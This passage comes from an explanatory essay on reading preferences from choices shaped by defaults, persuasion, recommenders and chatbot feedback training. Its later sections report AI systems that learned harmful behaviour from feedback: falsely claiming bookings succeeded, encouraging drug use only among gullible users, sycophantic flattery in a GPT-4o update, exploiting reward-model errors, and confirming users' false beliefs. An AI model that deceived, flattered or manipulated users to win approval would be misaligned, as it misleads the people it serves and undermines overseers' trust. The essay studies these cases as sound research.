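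Such models give precise answers, but often several models fit the choices about equally well and imply different preferences. Even the correct model is sometimes not enough to recover a person's preferences. Benkert and Netzer (2018), in *Informational Requirements of Nudging*, show this for an analyst who knows exactly how a person makes decisions and can observe her choices under as many frames as he likes.

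Suppose a woman books hotels on a website that lists two of four hotels, A, B, C and D, on its first page and the other two on its second. She books the hotel she likes best among those on the first page that have rooms, and turns to the second page only if both are full. When the first page lists A and B, her bookings over time reveal that she prefers A to B and C to D. When it lists A and D, they reveal that she prefers A to D and C to B. Her two favourites must therefore be A and C. The website can help her by putting both on the first page, even though it doesn't know which of the two she likes better.

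Now suppose she is satisfied with either of her two favourites, A and C, and books whichever she sees first on the list, regardless of which she prefers. Even if the analyst tries every possible order, he will never find out which one she prefers, so he can't tell which order would be better for her. Benkert and Netzer prove that the same problem arises with people who always choose the default. Unlike the observer in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, this analyst knows precisely how people turn their wants into behaviour, but he still can't recover what they want.

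Even when a model makes it possible to recover someone's preferences, the analyst may need an impractical amount of data. With the two-page website, observations under only two or three arrangements are enough to find the best one. For some other models, the number required is as large as the number of ways to rank the options, which is 24 for four options and more than 3.6 million for ten.

Goldin and Reck's estimates for people who follow the default still have this problem. They rely on information about other people, or about the same kind of people in conditions that make them less susceptible. This is reasonable if the comparison is good, but it does not infer a person's preferences from that person's own choice.

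### When the influence is persuasion

Defaults suit this method unusually well because they rarely change what people want, and an experimenter can easily make either option the default. Persuasion attempts usually violate at least one of the four assumptions.

Most importantly, persuasion can change preferences. The method would assume that the man who buys the desk lamp only after seeing the advertisement has had one preference, which the advertisement may have hidden, when he has had two. People who would buy the lamp with or without the advertisement presumably want it in both cases, so the analyst can still infer something about their preferences. For everyone else, she first has to decide whether to estimate what they wanted before the advertisement or what they want after it.

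Information causes a similar difficulty. Even a default can inform people if they take it as advice. Goldin and Reck considered whether new employees took the pension plan's default as the firm's recommendation. They doubt it, because employees hired before the change might then have moved their contributions to the new default rate too, and they did not. An advertisement is much more likely than a default to change what people believe about the product, so an analyst would need to show that it didn't.

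Persuasion can also provoke resistance, which breaks the assumption that nobody reacts against the push. This occasionally happens even with defaults. *The death of defaults?* (Collins, 2015) recounts a talk in which the behavioural economist Shlomo Benartzi described online experiments where people went out of their way to untick pre-ticked boxes. In the shop example with distrustful customers, the method would count all 65 refusers as not wanting the product, although 25 of them valued it. Goldin and Reck checked their pension data for resistance by grouping employees by pay, age, sex and race, and found that automatic enrolment raised participation in every group. An advertiser could run the same check, which can detect that a message puts off a whole group, but not that it puts off a few people in a group where it wins over many more.

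Most persuasion also pushes only one way. A shop has no reason to talk customers out of buying, so it is in the same position as the company that only uses an opt-out form. A stronger push widens the range for how many customers might want to share. If 65% agree, between 0% and 65% want to, and if a dark pattern gets 95% to agree, the range is 0% to 95%. The company could narrow the range by keeping sharing as the default but making it easier to refuse. If agreement then fell to 50%, it would know that at most half of its customers want to share. To find the minimum, it would have to let some customers choose without the push, or push them the other way.

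Two further problems are common in advertising. Companies often show advertisements to the people they expect to respond, so those who see them differ from those who don't. Standard methods for dealing with this include comparing similar people and tracking how both groups change over time, and Goldin and Reck's appendix shows how to combine such methods with their formula. Deception is harder to fix. If a company misleads customers about what it does with their data, some will share it on both the opt-in and opt-out forms without wanting what they have agreed to. Analysts using the method would count these customers as consistent and conclude that they prefer to share.

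### Adjusting chatbot rankings for style

AI developers use a similar correction when they rank chatbots. On Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, users ask a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies many reward models. Users may vote for an answer because it is long or neatly formatted, so in 2024 LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, added features of style to the formula:

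P(left-hand model wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s))

s = β_left − β_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each model has a score β. Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature of style, such as length or the number of headings, lists or bold phrases. Each γ measures how much that feature sways voters, and the site estimates all the βs and γs together from the votes. If every z is zero, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. The style-controlled ranking uses only the βs, so it estimates which model would win if both answers had the same style.

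Suppose one model beats another in 60% of votes, so s averages about 0.41. If the first model's answers are longer and the regression attributes all of the 0.41 to length, the two models get the same score, and the one that wins more often no longer ranks higher.

Style control has become a standard tool. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the open-source code for the site's leaderboard, includes a style-controlled ranking among its worked examples. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival ranking that controls for an answer's length, formatting and loading time.

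The adjustment treats style as a frame, something that affects votes but not how good an answer is. That is plausible for a row of unnecessary headings. It is less plausible for a numbered list that makes instructions easier to follow, or for a longer answer that mentions a side effect the shorter one left out. Loading time has nothing to do with what an answer says, but users may reasonably prefer a faster chatbot. The unadjusted ranking makes the opposite assumption, that style is worth exactly as much as its effect on votes. An analyst could choose a value between the two by adding back a fraction w of the effect of style:

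adjusted difference = β_left − β_right + w(γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

In the example, the wordier model would win 50% of votes if w is 0, about 55% if w is one half and 60% if w is 1. The votes determine the γs but not w, because a vote for a longer answer looks the same whether the extra length helped the user or merely impressed her. Someone has to decide how much of the effect counts, as with the rude chocolate seller's manners.

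Even if style is worth nothing, the γs may be wrong, because answer length is not randomly assigned. If longer answers tend to have more content, the regression will attribute to length some of the votes that were due to content, and the adjustment will penalise thorough answers. An experimenter could avoid this by rewriting the same answers in different styles and randomly choosing which version each user sees. The correction also covers only the features that have been measured. Votes that a model wins by sounding confident or flattering users still raise its score if the formula has no z for confidence or flattery.

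## What do AI systems learn from responses they have influenced?

When a developer trains a chatbot on users' votes, later votes come from people reacting to answers that earlier votes helped to shape. A website that only ranks chatbots does not change them. Video apps, news feeds and online shops have the same loop as chatbot training. They show people something, record their responses, treat these as preferences and use them to decide what to show next.

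Suppose a video app learns what Maya likes from what she watches. At first she watches cooking and history videos equally often, so the app predicts her next choice correctly half the time. It happens to show her slightly more cooking. She follows a few cooks and loses track of the history channels, and a year later nine in ten of the videos she watches are about cooking. The app now predicts her choices correctly 90% of the time, and its engineers conclude that it has learned what she likes.

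Ashton and Franklin argue in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (2022) that such a record can't show whether a system is serving its users well or has changed them so that it seems to. The app may have detected that Maya liked cooking more all along. Her taste may have changed for reasons of her own, such as moving to a flat with a better kitchen. Or the app may have led her to behave in the way that raises its score. Her viewing history could be identical in all three cases.

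No one has to intend the third outcome. Ashton and Franklin point out that recommenders show popular items more often, which makes them more popular, and that people tend to like what they see often. Together these effects make users more alike. In a follow-up, *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022), they add that a recommender can predict people better by making them more predictable, as several simulations have shown. Maya's app could produce this outcome without the multi-step planning that led Carroll and colleagues' imaginary system to convert Bob.

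Maya may be glad that she took up cooking. Ashton and Franklin therefore want systems to consider which changes people would welcome, though they concede that a system could also influence which changes people welcome.

The app acts on all its users, so recording more of them would not help. According to *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)*, Hardt and colleagues (2022) call a firm's ability to change the people its algorithm acts on "performative power". To estimate this power, a firm would need to know how those people would have behaved under a different algorithm, which its ordinary logs don't contain.

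### One user, two selves

Engagement can mislead a platform about what users want, even if their tastes don't change. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may wish someone would take the bowl away.

Kleinberg and colleagues model a user as two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. It gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Watching an item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. With probability p, which they call "moreishness", an item hooks the impulsive self and the user goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self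 can leave only after an item that doesn't hook the impulsive self.

A visit therefore has two phases. While the reflective self still wants to watch, the user gets through 1/(1 − q) items on average, each with a net benefit of v − W. The user then watches another p/(1 − p) items on average, which bring the reflective self nothing and cost it W each. Adding the phases gives

items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

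benefit to the reflective self = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose an item is worth 2, the time it takes is worth 1, and q is one half. The next table shows what happens as the platform picks more moreish items.

| Moreishness (p) | Items the reflective self wants | Further items | Total watched | Benefit to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
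| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 3/4 | – | – | 0 (does not open the app) | 0 |

A platform that tests different selections and keeps whichever produces the longest visits will move from the first row to the third. Engagement doubles while the benefit to the user falls to zero. If the platform goes any further, the user's reflective self expects opening the app to do more harm than good, and stays away. The engineers would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse. This failure doesn't depend on greed, because Kleinberg and colleagues assume throughout that the platform wants only to make its users happy.

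A longer visit can also mean that the user benefits more. If the platform sets p to zero and raises q from one half to two thirds by finding videos that hold the reflective self's interest for longer, the user again watches three items, but the benefit is 3 instead of 1.

Engagement can also be a good guide only up to a point. Suppose that more moreish items are also more enjoyable, so that v = 2 + 2p. The benefit then rises from 2 to a peak of 3 as the average visit grows from two items to three, and falls to zero at about 7.4 items. A platform that measures only the length of visits can't tell when it has passed the peak.

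The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's real ones. Hausman questioned this kind of assumption in the case of Mary and her chocolate mousse, and someone who enjoys an aimless evening of videos might reject it. Kleinberg and colleagues offer some evidence that many users would not. In experiments, people who were induced to stay off social media did not seem less happy, and some seemed happier. The model also assumes that users accurately predict how much good a visit will do them. A user who overestimates this could keep returning even though the visits leave them worse off, and the platform would never see the collapse in use that might have alerted it to the problem.

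### From simulated users to ChatGPT

With chatbots, the recorded response is often a thumbs-up. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested what a chatbot learns if developers train it to get as many thumbs-ups as possible. The study used a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had other language models play the users.

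In one setting, users asked a chatbot for help with a booking, but the booking tool always failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot mentioned it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea. In another setting, users described temptations such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage those who would reward it for doing so, even when they were only 2% of users. It identified them from what they revealed about themselves and behaved properly with everyone else, so its average behaviour across all users would have looked almost normal.

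The researchers described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and designed the feedback these users gave. The experiments therefore show what training on such feedback can do, but not how common that feedback is. Wen and colleagues found a related problem with human evaluators. As Williams and colleagues summarise it, RLHF can lead models to mislead annotators into giving incorrect feedback on factual and coding questions.

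A version of the problem reached the public when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please. Besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April and explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

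OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, and their relative weights affect how the models behave. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen without any change to the primary signal. Suppose an honest answer scores 7 on the primary signal and 4 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9.

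| Weight on thumbs | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.0 | 5.0 | Honest answer |
| 20% | 6.4 | 5.8 | Honest answer |
| 40% | 5.8 | 6.6 | Flattering answer |

In the last row, the honest answer still scores higher on the primary signal, but that signal no longer has enough weight to decide the outcome. The outcome changes when the weight on thumbs passes two sevenths, or about 29%. A developer who had tried 20% and seen no harm might not expect 40% to reverse the result.

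The thumbs signal may not be the only cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and says that the changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data had each looked beneficial individually. It also says that ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

Several tests should have caught the problem. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, generally looked good, but none of those it relied on to approve releases measured sycophancy. The company also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and how much people use the model. If flattering answers had got thumbs-ups in training, they would get them in the trial too, so the trial was not an independent check.

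Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable response from users. It later called this the wrong decision. The company was in much the same position as the shop that kept its strong push because it got the most yeses, except that OpenAI also had the testers' impression as evidence.

### Hearts and goodbyes

OpenAI changed several things at once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of user feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at Meta that isolates this effect better. Users of the company's chatbot can react to a reply with a heart, and do so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these hearts, then trained three versions of the chatbot, giving the predictions a different weight in each. The weights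 on helpfulness and safety stayed the same. Each version answered at least a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give hearts as they leave, and in the training data a reply containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average reply to have a heart. So the chatbot learned to say goodbye to people who were not leaving. One user typed gibberish several times and got a fond goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

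But goodbyes probably account for little of the increase in hearts. Even if saying "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, adding it to another 2.1% of replies would raise the total by only about 2%, not 28%. Han and colleagues think that a more cheerful tone caused most of the increase. That may be a real improvement for some users, since the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where warmth is part of what people want. The drop in the helpfulness score suggests that replies became less helpful, but that score comes from another reward model, trained on the choices of paid annotators, who may not want what users want.

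Han and colleagues call hearts a solid proxy for user satisfaction, based on two findings. New users who gave hearts to a larger share of replies were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week, with 8% higher odds for each additional ten percentage points. The reward model also predicted hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in how many hearts users gave.

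The correlation shows that the reward model could predict a response, but not that the response reflects what users want. The link with later use is only partial evidence that it does, because coming back is also a form of engagement. Developers had not trained any of the ten versions to get hearts. A heart may be a fair sign of a good conversation in that case, but it may stop being one once developers train a chatbot to get hearts. The reward model also sometimes gave lower scores to justified refusals, since people seldom give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request.

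### Training for engagement

A larger project at Meta had similar trouble with thumbs-ups. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters for users to chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The project aimed to increase engagement, and seven of the eight versions released after the public launch did so in week-long randomised trials. The largest rises were 8.8% in "breadth" and 19.4% in "depth", the company's two measures of engagement.

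The researchers had models that predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or carry on chatting. They decided not to train the chatbot directly on these predictions, for reasons that have to do with how people use the button:

- People rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question. They wait for the final answer, so the prediction favours long answers over asking what the user meant.
- People often give it at the end of a chat, when flattery and good wishes are common.
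- Some activities, such as romantic role-play and making images, attract very different proportions of positive and negative ratings. A reward model can therefore predict well by recognising the activity, without judging the reply.
- The user's mood earlier in the conversation affects the prediction too much, and the latest reply too little.

A developer can misread a sincere thumbs-up by attributing it to the last reply when something else prompted it, even if the user was neither confused nor manipulated.

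Version 12 shows that optimizing a chatbot too heavily against a reward model can make it worse. A reward model trained on user conversations scored this version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range of 50–65%. But a reward model trained on internal conversations did so only 43.7% of the time, and in the trial with real users, depth fell by 2.9% while breadth hardly changed. The chatbot also used far more emoji. Nie and colleagues concluded that the training had exploited errors in the reward model, and they now treat an unusually high score as a warning.

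They could recognise this failure because engagement fell. A version that raised engagement by appealing to the impulsive self would count as a success under the same check. The 19.4% gain in depth may mean that conversations got better or that they got harder to leave. Both produce longer visits in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, and neither of Meta's measures was designed to distinguish them.

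A habit can also persist in the loop without being rewarded. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the text that the reward model scored, yet the average number of emoji in a reply rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of training. The training prompts were earlier conversations that contained emoji, and the chatbot copied their style. If an earlier version picked up a habit because users responded well to it, later versions can learn it from the transcripts.

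Developers nevertheless have a strong reason to keep using recent conversations. Nie and colleagues found that training prompts from the latest version of the chatbot produced 10.6% more depth than prompts from older versions. Recent conversations show how people respond to the current chatbot, which developers need to know to improve engagement, but the chatbot has also influenced every one of these conversations.

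### What users of Claude approve of

Thumbs-ups matter most when people ask a chatbot for help with decisions about their own lives. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines whether users approve of conversations that could lead them away from their own values. It studies conversations with Claude, the AI assistant made by Anthropic, where two of the paper's four authors work.

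Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit them. A transcript rarely shows what someone values, so they mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, which is whether a conversation is of a kind that could have such an effect. They distinguished three forms:

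- Reality distortion potential, for example when Claude confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against him.
- Value judgement distortion potential, for example when a user asks Claude to decide whether she is a good person.
- Action distortion potential, for example when a user has Claude write the messages he sends to his girlfriend.

Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each form as absent, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale.

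The researchers applied this method to 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Anthropic's summary of the study puts severe cases at about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%.

To find out what users thought, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-ups among flagged conversations with the share among all rated conversations. They also looked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user saying she regretted sending a message.

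| Form of distortion | Thumbs-ups when potential was moderate or severe | Thumbs-ups when it seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above the baseline | Above the baseline |
| Value judgement | Above the baseline | Well below the baseline |
| Action | Above the baseline | Well below the baseline |

Users approved of conversations with disempowerment potential more often than of others. The pattern was similar for every subject, so it is unlikely that people simply give higher ratings when they talk about personal matters. But the ratings don't show how the same users would have judged a more careful reply. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, and people who rate may differ from those who don't.

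The low ratings in the last column are weaker evidence than they look. The researchers often identified these cases by expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret are less likely to give a thumbs-up. Someone who sent a message Claude had written would not have counted if they were happy with the result, or if they regretted it a week later and never told Claude. The figures therefore can't show how often people come to regret such conversations, only that people's ratings can reflect a bad outcome when they notice it before rating.

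People who adopted a false belief usually noticed nothing wrong. Some thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and many appeared to act on their new beliefs by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. To them the conversation had been very helpful, so they had good reason to rate it highly. In the December sample, the researchers detected signs of adopted false beliefs, which ratings fail to reveal, in 0.048% of conversations, compared with 0.018% for actions that went against the user's values.

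### Do users want to defer?

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings could mean either that short-term approval is a poor guide to what is good for people, or that people really do want to be told what to do ("a robust human desire to defer").

The second reading has some support. Anthropic notes that users were not passively manipulated. They asked Claude what to do, whether they were in the wrong and what to write, and they rarely objected to the answers. Sharma and colleagues also accept that deferring is not disempowering in itself, since patients reasonably defer to doctors. If a man asks which of two jobs to take, gets a clear answer and gives it a thumbs-up, the rating may be good evidence that he wanted someone to decide for him, even though it is poor evidence that the job suits him.

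Users partly drove these conversations. In most cases of reality distortion, a user sought confirmation of a suspicion, Claude confirmed it, and the user built a larger suspicion on it. Training on the ratings would teach the model to confirm what people already suspect, and they might then reward those confirmations with more thumbs-ups.

### What the reward model rewards

Developers don't usually train on raw thumbs-ups alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 3,600 artificial conversations that invited a disempowering reply and kept the 360 most likely to get one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged which supported disempowerment.

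The researchers then used best-of-N, which takes N replies and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. A larger N gives the reward model more influence. Suppose half of all replies are disempowering. If the reward model always scored those replies higher than the others, best-of-N would keep a disempowering reply 75% of the time with N = 2 and 94% of the time with N = 4. If it always scored them lower, the figures would be 25% and 6%. If its scores were unrelated to disempowerment, the figure would stay at 50%.

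The real reward model was closest to the last of these. Giving it more influence did not change the rate of disempowering replies much. This is better than the user ratings might suggest, because the reward model did not strongly prefer such replies. But it did not reliably disfavor them either, so training with it would leave them about as common as before. Sharma and colleagues infer that the reward model sometimes prefers a disempowering reply when a better one is available.

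The test's prompts were not typical of real use, and the model that judged the replies sometimes gave different verdicts on replies that seemed equivalent. Such random errors would make any reward model look more neutral than it is.

It is also unclear whether the loop has made Claude's conversations more disempowering over time. In the rated sample, the share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose during 2025, particularly after May, though it stayed below 10%. New Claude models came out around then, but the rise was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal troubles, or different kinds of people may have started leaving ratings. Better models may have contributed by making fewer ordinary mistakes, since users would then have sent fewer complaints about those and personal conversations would have made up more of the sample. Sharma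 and colleagues could not separate these explanations, even with half a million ratings.

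## Which signals can still be trusted?

Elena wants one audiobook, which costs $15. Before she can pay, the shop offers her a membership that is free for a month and then costs $12 a month. She can accept by pressing a large button, but to buy only the book she would have to find a grey link and click through two more pages. She presses the button, and the shop records a new member.

Three questions help to judge whether a record like this is good evidence of what someone wants:

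- Could the persuader have shaped it? The shop designed the page, and probably kept this design because it brought in members.
- Does the person bear a cost for it? If a response takes money or effort, people who don't want the thing have a reason not to give it. Joining cost Elena nothing that day, and declining would have been more work.
- Does it survive knowledge of the method used? If Elena learned that the shop had hidden the link on purpose, she might still be glad she joined, or she might want to leave.

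Her joining is poor evidence of what she values, because the shop influenced her decision, she gave up nothing to join, and nobody has told her how the page worked. Some of her later behavior will be better evidence.

### Choices under pressure

A customer who finds the grey link and clicks through both pages has resisted the shop's pressure, so he probably didn't want the membership, unless he acted out of distrust of the shop.

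Elena went along with the push when she joined, but she may resist later ones. Suppose the shop asks her three times to upgrade to a $20 family plan and she declines each time. She probably doesn't want the family plan, but we learn little about whether she wants the ordinary membership.

It is more informative to see how the same person chooses when someone pushes the other way. Suppose a public library urges customers to borrow audiobooks for free instead of joining. Half of all customers want the membership. When the shop pushes, 95% of them join, along with 60% of the others. When the library pushes, 70% and 5% do. If neither push changes what people want and they decide afresh each time, the possible patterns are:

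| When the shop pushes | When the library pushes | Customers who want the membership | Other customers | Chance that a customer with this pattern wants it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins | Joins | 66.5% | 3% | 96% |
| Joins | Declines | 28.5% | 57% | 33% |
| Declines | Declines | 1.5% | 38% | 4% |
| Declines | Joins | 3.5% | 2% | 64% |

A shop that sees only that Elena joined would estimate a 61% chance that she wants the membership. If she also joins when the library pushes, the chance rises to 96%, and if she declines, it falls to 33%.

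However, people often repeat their first answer instead of reconsidering, so the order of the persuasion attempts should be random. One persuader may also be much more persuasive than the other. Two persuaders who seem opposed can also share an interest. If a rival audiobook company argued against the shop, Elena would hear two arguments for a monthly subscription and none for the library.

### Leaving, complaining and rating later

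When the free month ends, the shop charges Elena $12. If she cancels, that is good evidence that she doesn't want to keep paying, because she has tried the service and may have cancelled even though the shop made it difficult. It is weaker evidence that she never wanted to join, because she may have finished the books she was interested in or lost her job.

Staying is harder to interpret. Suppose 100 people join through the obstructive page, of whom 60 want the membership and 40 don't. Each month, half of the remaining members who don't want it notice the charge, and two in five of those who notice get through the cancellation pages. After three months, about 20 of the 40 are still paying. If all 60 who want the membership have stayed, a remaining member has a 75% chance of wanting it. If cancelling took one click and everyone who noticed the charge left, only 5 of the 40 would remain, and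 the chance would be 92%. A long membership is therefore better evidence that someone wants it when the shop makes it easy to leave.

Refunds have a different weakness, because some people who wanted the service and used it will still request one to get their money back. People can express regret without giving anything up, and a lack of regret may only mean that the persuasion worked, as with the users who thanked Claude after apparently adopting false beliefs.

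Elena's rating after three months is more informative than her rating on the day she joins, because she has since used the service and seen the charges. But people tend to like what they have chosen, and the shop may ask when she is likely to be pleased, such as just after she finishes a book. It may also ask only current members. In the example with difficult cancellation, 75% of the remaining members want the membership, compared with 60% of everyone who joined. A fairer survey would fix the date in advance and include people who have left.

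The shop could also ask Elena about the page separately from the service. It could tell her how many people join when both buttons are the same size, then ask whether she is glad she joined. If she says yes, she still approves after learning how the page influences people. If she says she likes the books but resents the page, a single satisfaction score would have missed that distinction.

### Paying to receive or avoid an influence

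Researchers can also ask people to put a price on an attempt to influence them. Allcott and Kessler (2016), in *The Welfare Effects of Nudges*, did this for home energy reports, which are letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbours' and suggest ways to save. Evaluators usually judge these letters by how much energy people save in response, but Allcott and Kessler wanted to know whether recipients were better off.

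A gas company in upstate New York sent the reports to about 10,000 randomly chosen households during the winter of 2014–15. It then offered them choices between a cheque alone and a cheque with four more reports. A customer who preferred $9 and the reports to $10 alone valued the reports at $1 or more. One who preferred $5 alone to $10 and the reports would give up at least $5 to avoid them. The company said it would pick one of the choices at random and carry it out, so customers had a reason to answer truthfully.

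On average, people would pay about $2.80 for a second winter of reports. About one in five would pay $9 or more, while 34% would rather not receive the reports even for free. Most of that 34% were nearly indifferent, but about 15% of all respondents would give up at least a dollar to avoid the reports.

The reports cut gas use by about 1%, which saved the average household $5.23 over the second winter. If saving gas had been effortless, people who understood how much they would save should have been willing to pay about $5 for the reports. They were willing to pay only about half that, probably because saving gas also took time, reduced their comfort or disturbed their peace of mind. J-PAL's *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, which summarises later estimates from the same study, values these losses at about $2.10 per household. Ignoring them makes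 the reports look almost four times as beneficial as they were. Gas bills could not have revealed these losses, because a household would have used the same amount of gas whether it turned down the heating gladly or out of guilt.

The study also comes close to testing whether people still approve of the reports when they know the method. Some surveys, chosen at random, reminded people that the reports compared them with their neighbours. According to J-PAL, this lowered the amount they would pay by $0.69, so most of the value remained. Heavy users were more likely to say that the reports made them feel guilty or pressured. Yet in the phone survey, 49% said they would like the reports less without the comparison, and only 11% said more. Some people may find the comparison both useful and unpleasant.

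The company that sent the reports also asked the questions, and the phone script in Allcott and Kessler's appendix begins by naming it, so some customers may have answered favorably out of politeness. Only 24.5% of households answered, and those who returned the first survey valued the reports at $4.36 on average, compared with $2.58 for those who returned only a follow-up. This suggests that people who liked the reports answered sooner. The lottery also had a 98.6% chance of drawing one particular question out of seven. If customers had known this, they would have had little reason to think hard about the other six.

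The wording of a payment question can matter even more. Sunstein (2026), in *Social media, wasting time, and product traps*, reports a national survey that used hypothetical questions, in which the median Facebook user would pay $5 a month to use the platform but would demand $99 a month to stop. Sunstein suspects that many people named a low price to protest paying for something that had been free. He also suspects that people who name a price for giving something up don't think enough about what else they could do with the money. He therefore doubts that either figure measures how much good Facebook does its users.

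A payment can also depend on what everyone else is doing. Sunstein describes an experiment in which American students would demand an average of $59 to leave TikTok for a month, but would pay $28 to have everyone at their college, themselves included, leave. Someone who saw only the $59 would conclude that TikTok was making these students better off, even though many of them wished it did not exist.

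Elena's $12 a month pays for audiobooks, so it can't show what she thinks of the shop's methods. To find out, the shop could offer her a dollar off each month if she stops receiving its recommendations. If she declines, she presumably values them. The shop could also offer new customers a dollar off for using the obstructive page instead of a plain one. Anyone who turned down that discount would be paying to avoid the obstruction, and probably no one would pay to receive it.

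### Choosing again after a break

People who have spent time away from a persuader can compare life with and without it. Sunstein recounts an experiment by Hunt Allcott and other economists, who recruited 2,743 Facebook users and asked how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The median answer was $100. Of the 61% who asked for less than $102, the researchers paid a random half to deactivate.

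People who left Facebook became slightly happier, less anxious, less depressed and more satisfied with their lives. The improvement was 25–40% as large as the usual benefit of therapy. Several weeks after the break, they reported using the Facebook app less than before. But when asked how much they would need to be paid to stay off for another month, their median answer was still about $86.

The drop from $100 to $86 may overstate how much people corrected their answers once they knew what they were missing, because the two figures describe different groups. The $100 is the median for everyone who signed up, but only people who had asked for less than $102 could take part in the break, and their median was probably below $100 to begin with. Comparing their later answers with those of the randomly chosen group that stayed on Facebook would avoid this problem.

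It is also unclear why people wanted $86 to repeat a month off Facebook that had improved their mood. They may have stuck close to the figure they first gave, not connected the improvement with leaving Facebook, or wanted something other than a better mood. People who left knew less about politics afterwards, and Sunstein suggests that some might accept a little more anxiety in return for staying informed or in touch with friends. If so, the $86 partly reflects values that a researcher who looked only at mood would miss.

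Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, ran a much larger experiment before the 2020 US election, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks and the rest $25 to stay off for one. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook users and 0.04 for Instagram users, compared with 0.27 for the average psychological intervention. The Instagram result was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they tested.

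Reviews of the wider evidence disagree on whether social media breaks help. *Am I Happier Without You?*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, finds a small benefit, while *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports on a review that found none.

In the larger experiment, people spent most of the time they saved by leaving Facebook, and all of the time they saved by leaving Instagram, on other phone apps. Those apps may also have been trying to influence them, so taking a break from one source doesn't necessarily free people from persuasion.

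The shop could pause Elena's membership for two months, send her no messages, and then offer her two equally prominent buttons, one to restart and one to leave. If she restarts at $12 a month, she probably wants the membership, because she now knows the service, is paying for it, and isn't being pushed. But if the shop has locked the books she saved, she may restart only to get them back. If she doesn't restart, she may have forgotten about the membership, so the shop should check that she saw the buttons.

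### Settings people choose for themselves

Someone who changes a setting is deciding what should happen later, often when nothing tempting is on the screen. If Elena turns off automatic renewal, that is fairly good evidence that she doesn't want to pay indefinitely, because she has to find the option and accept that her membership will end. If she leaves renewal on, the shop learns little, because it switched renewal on for her.

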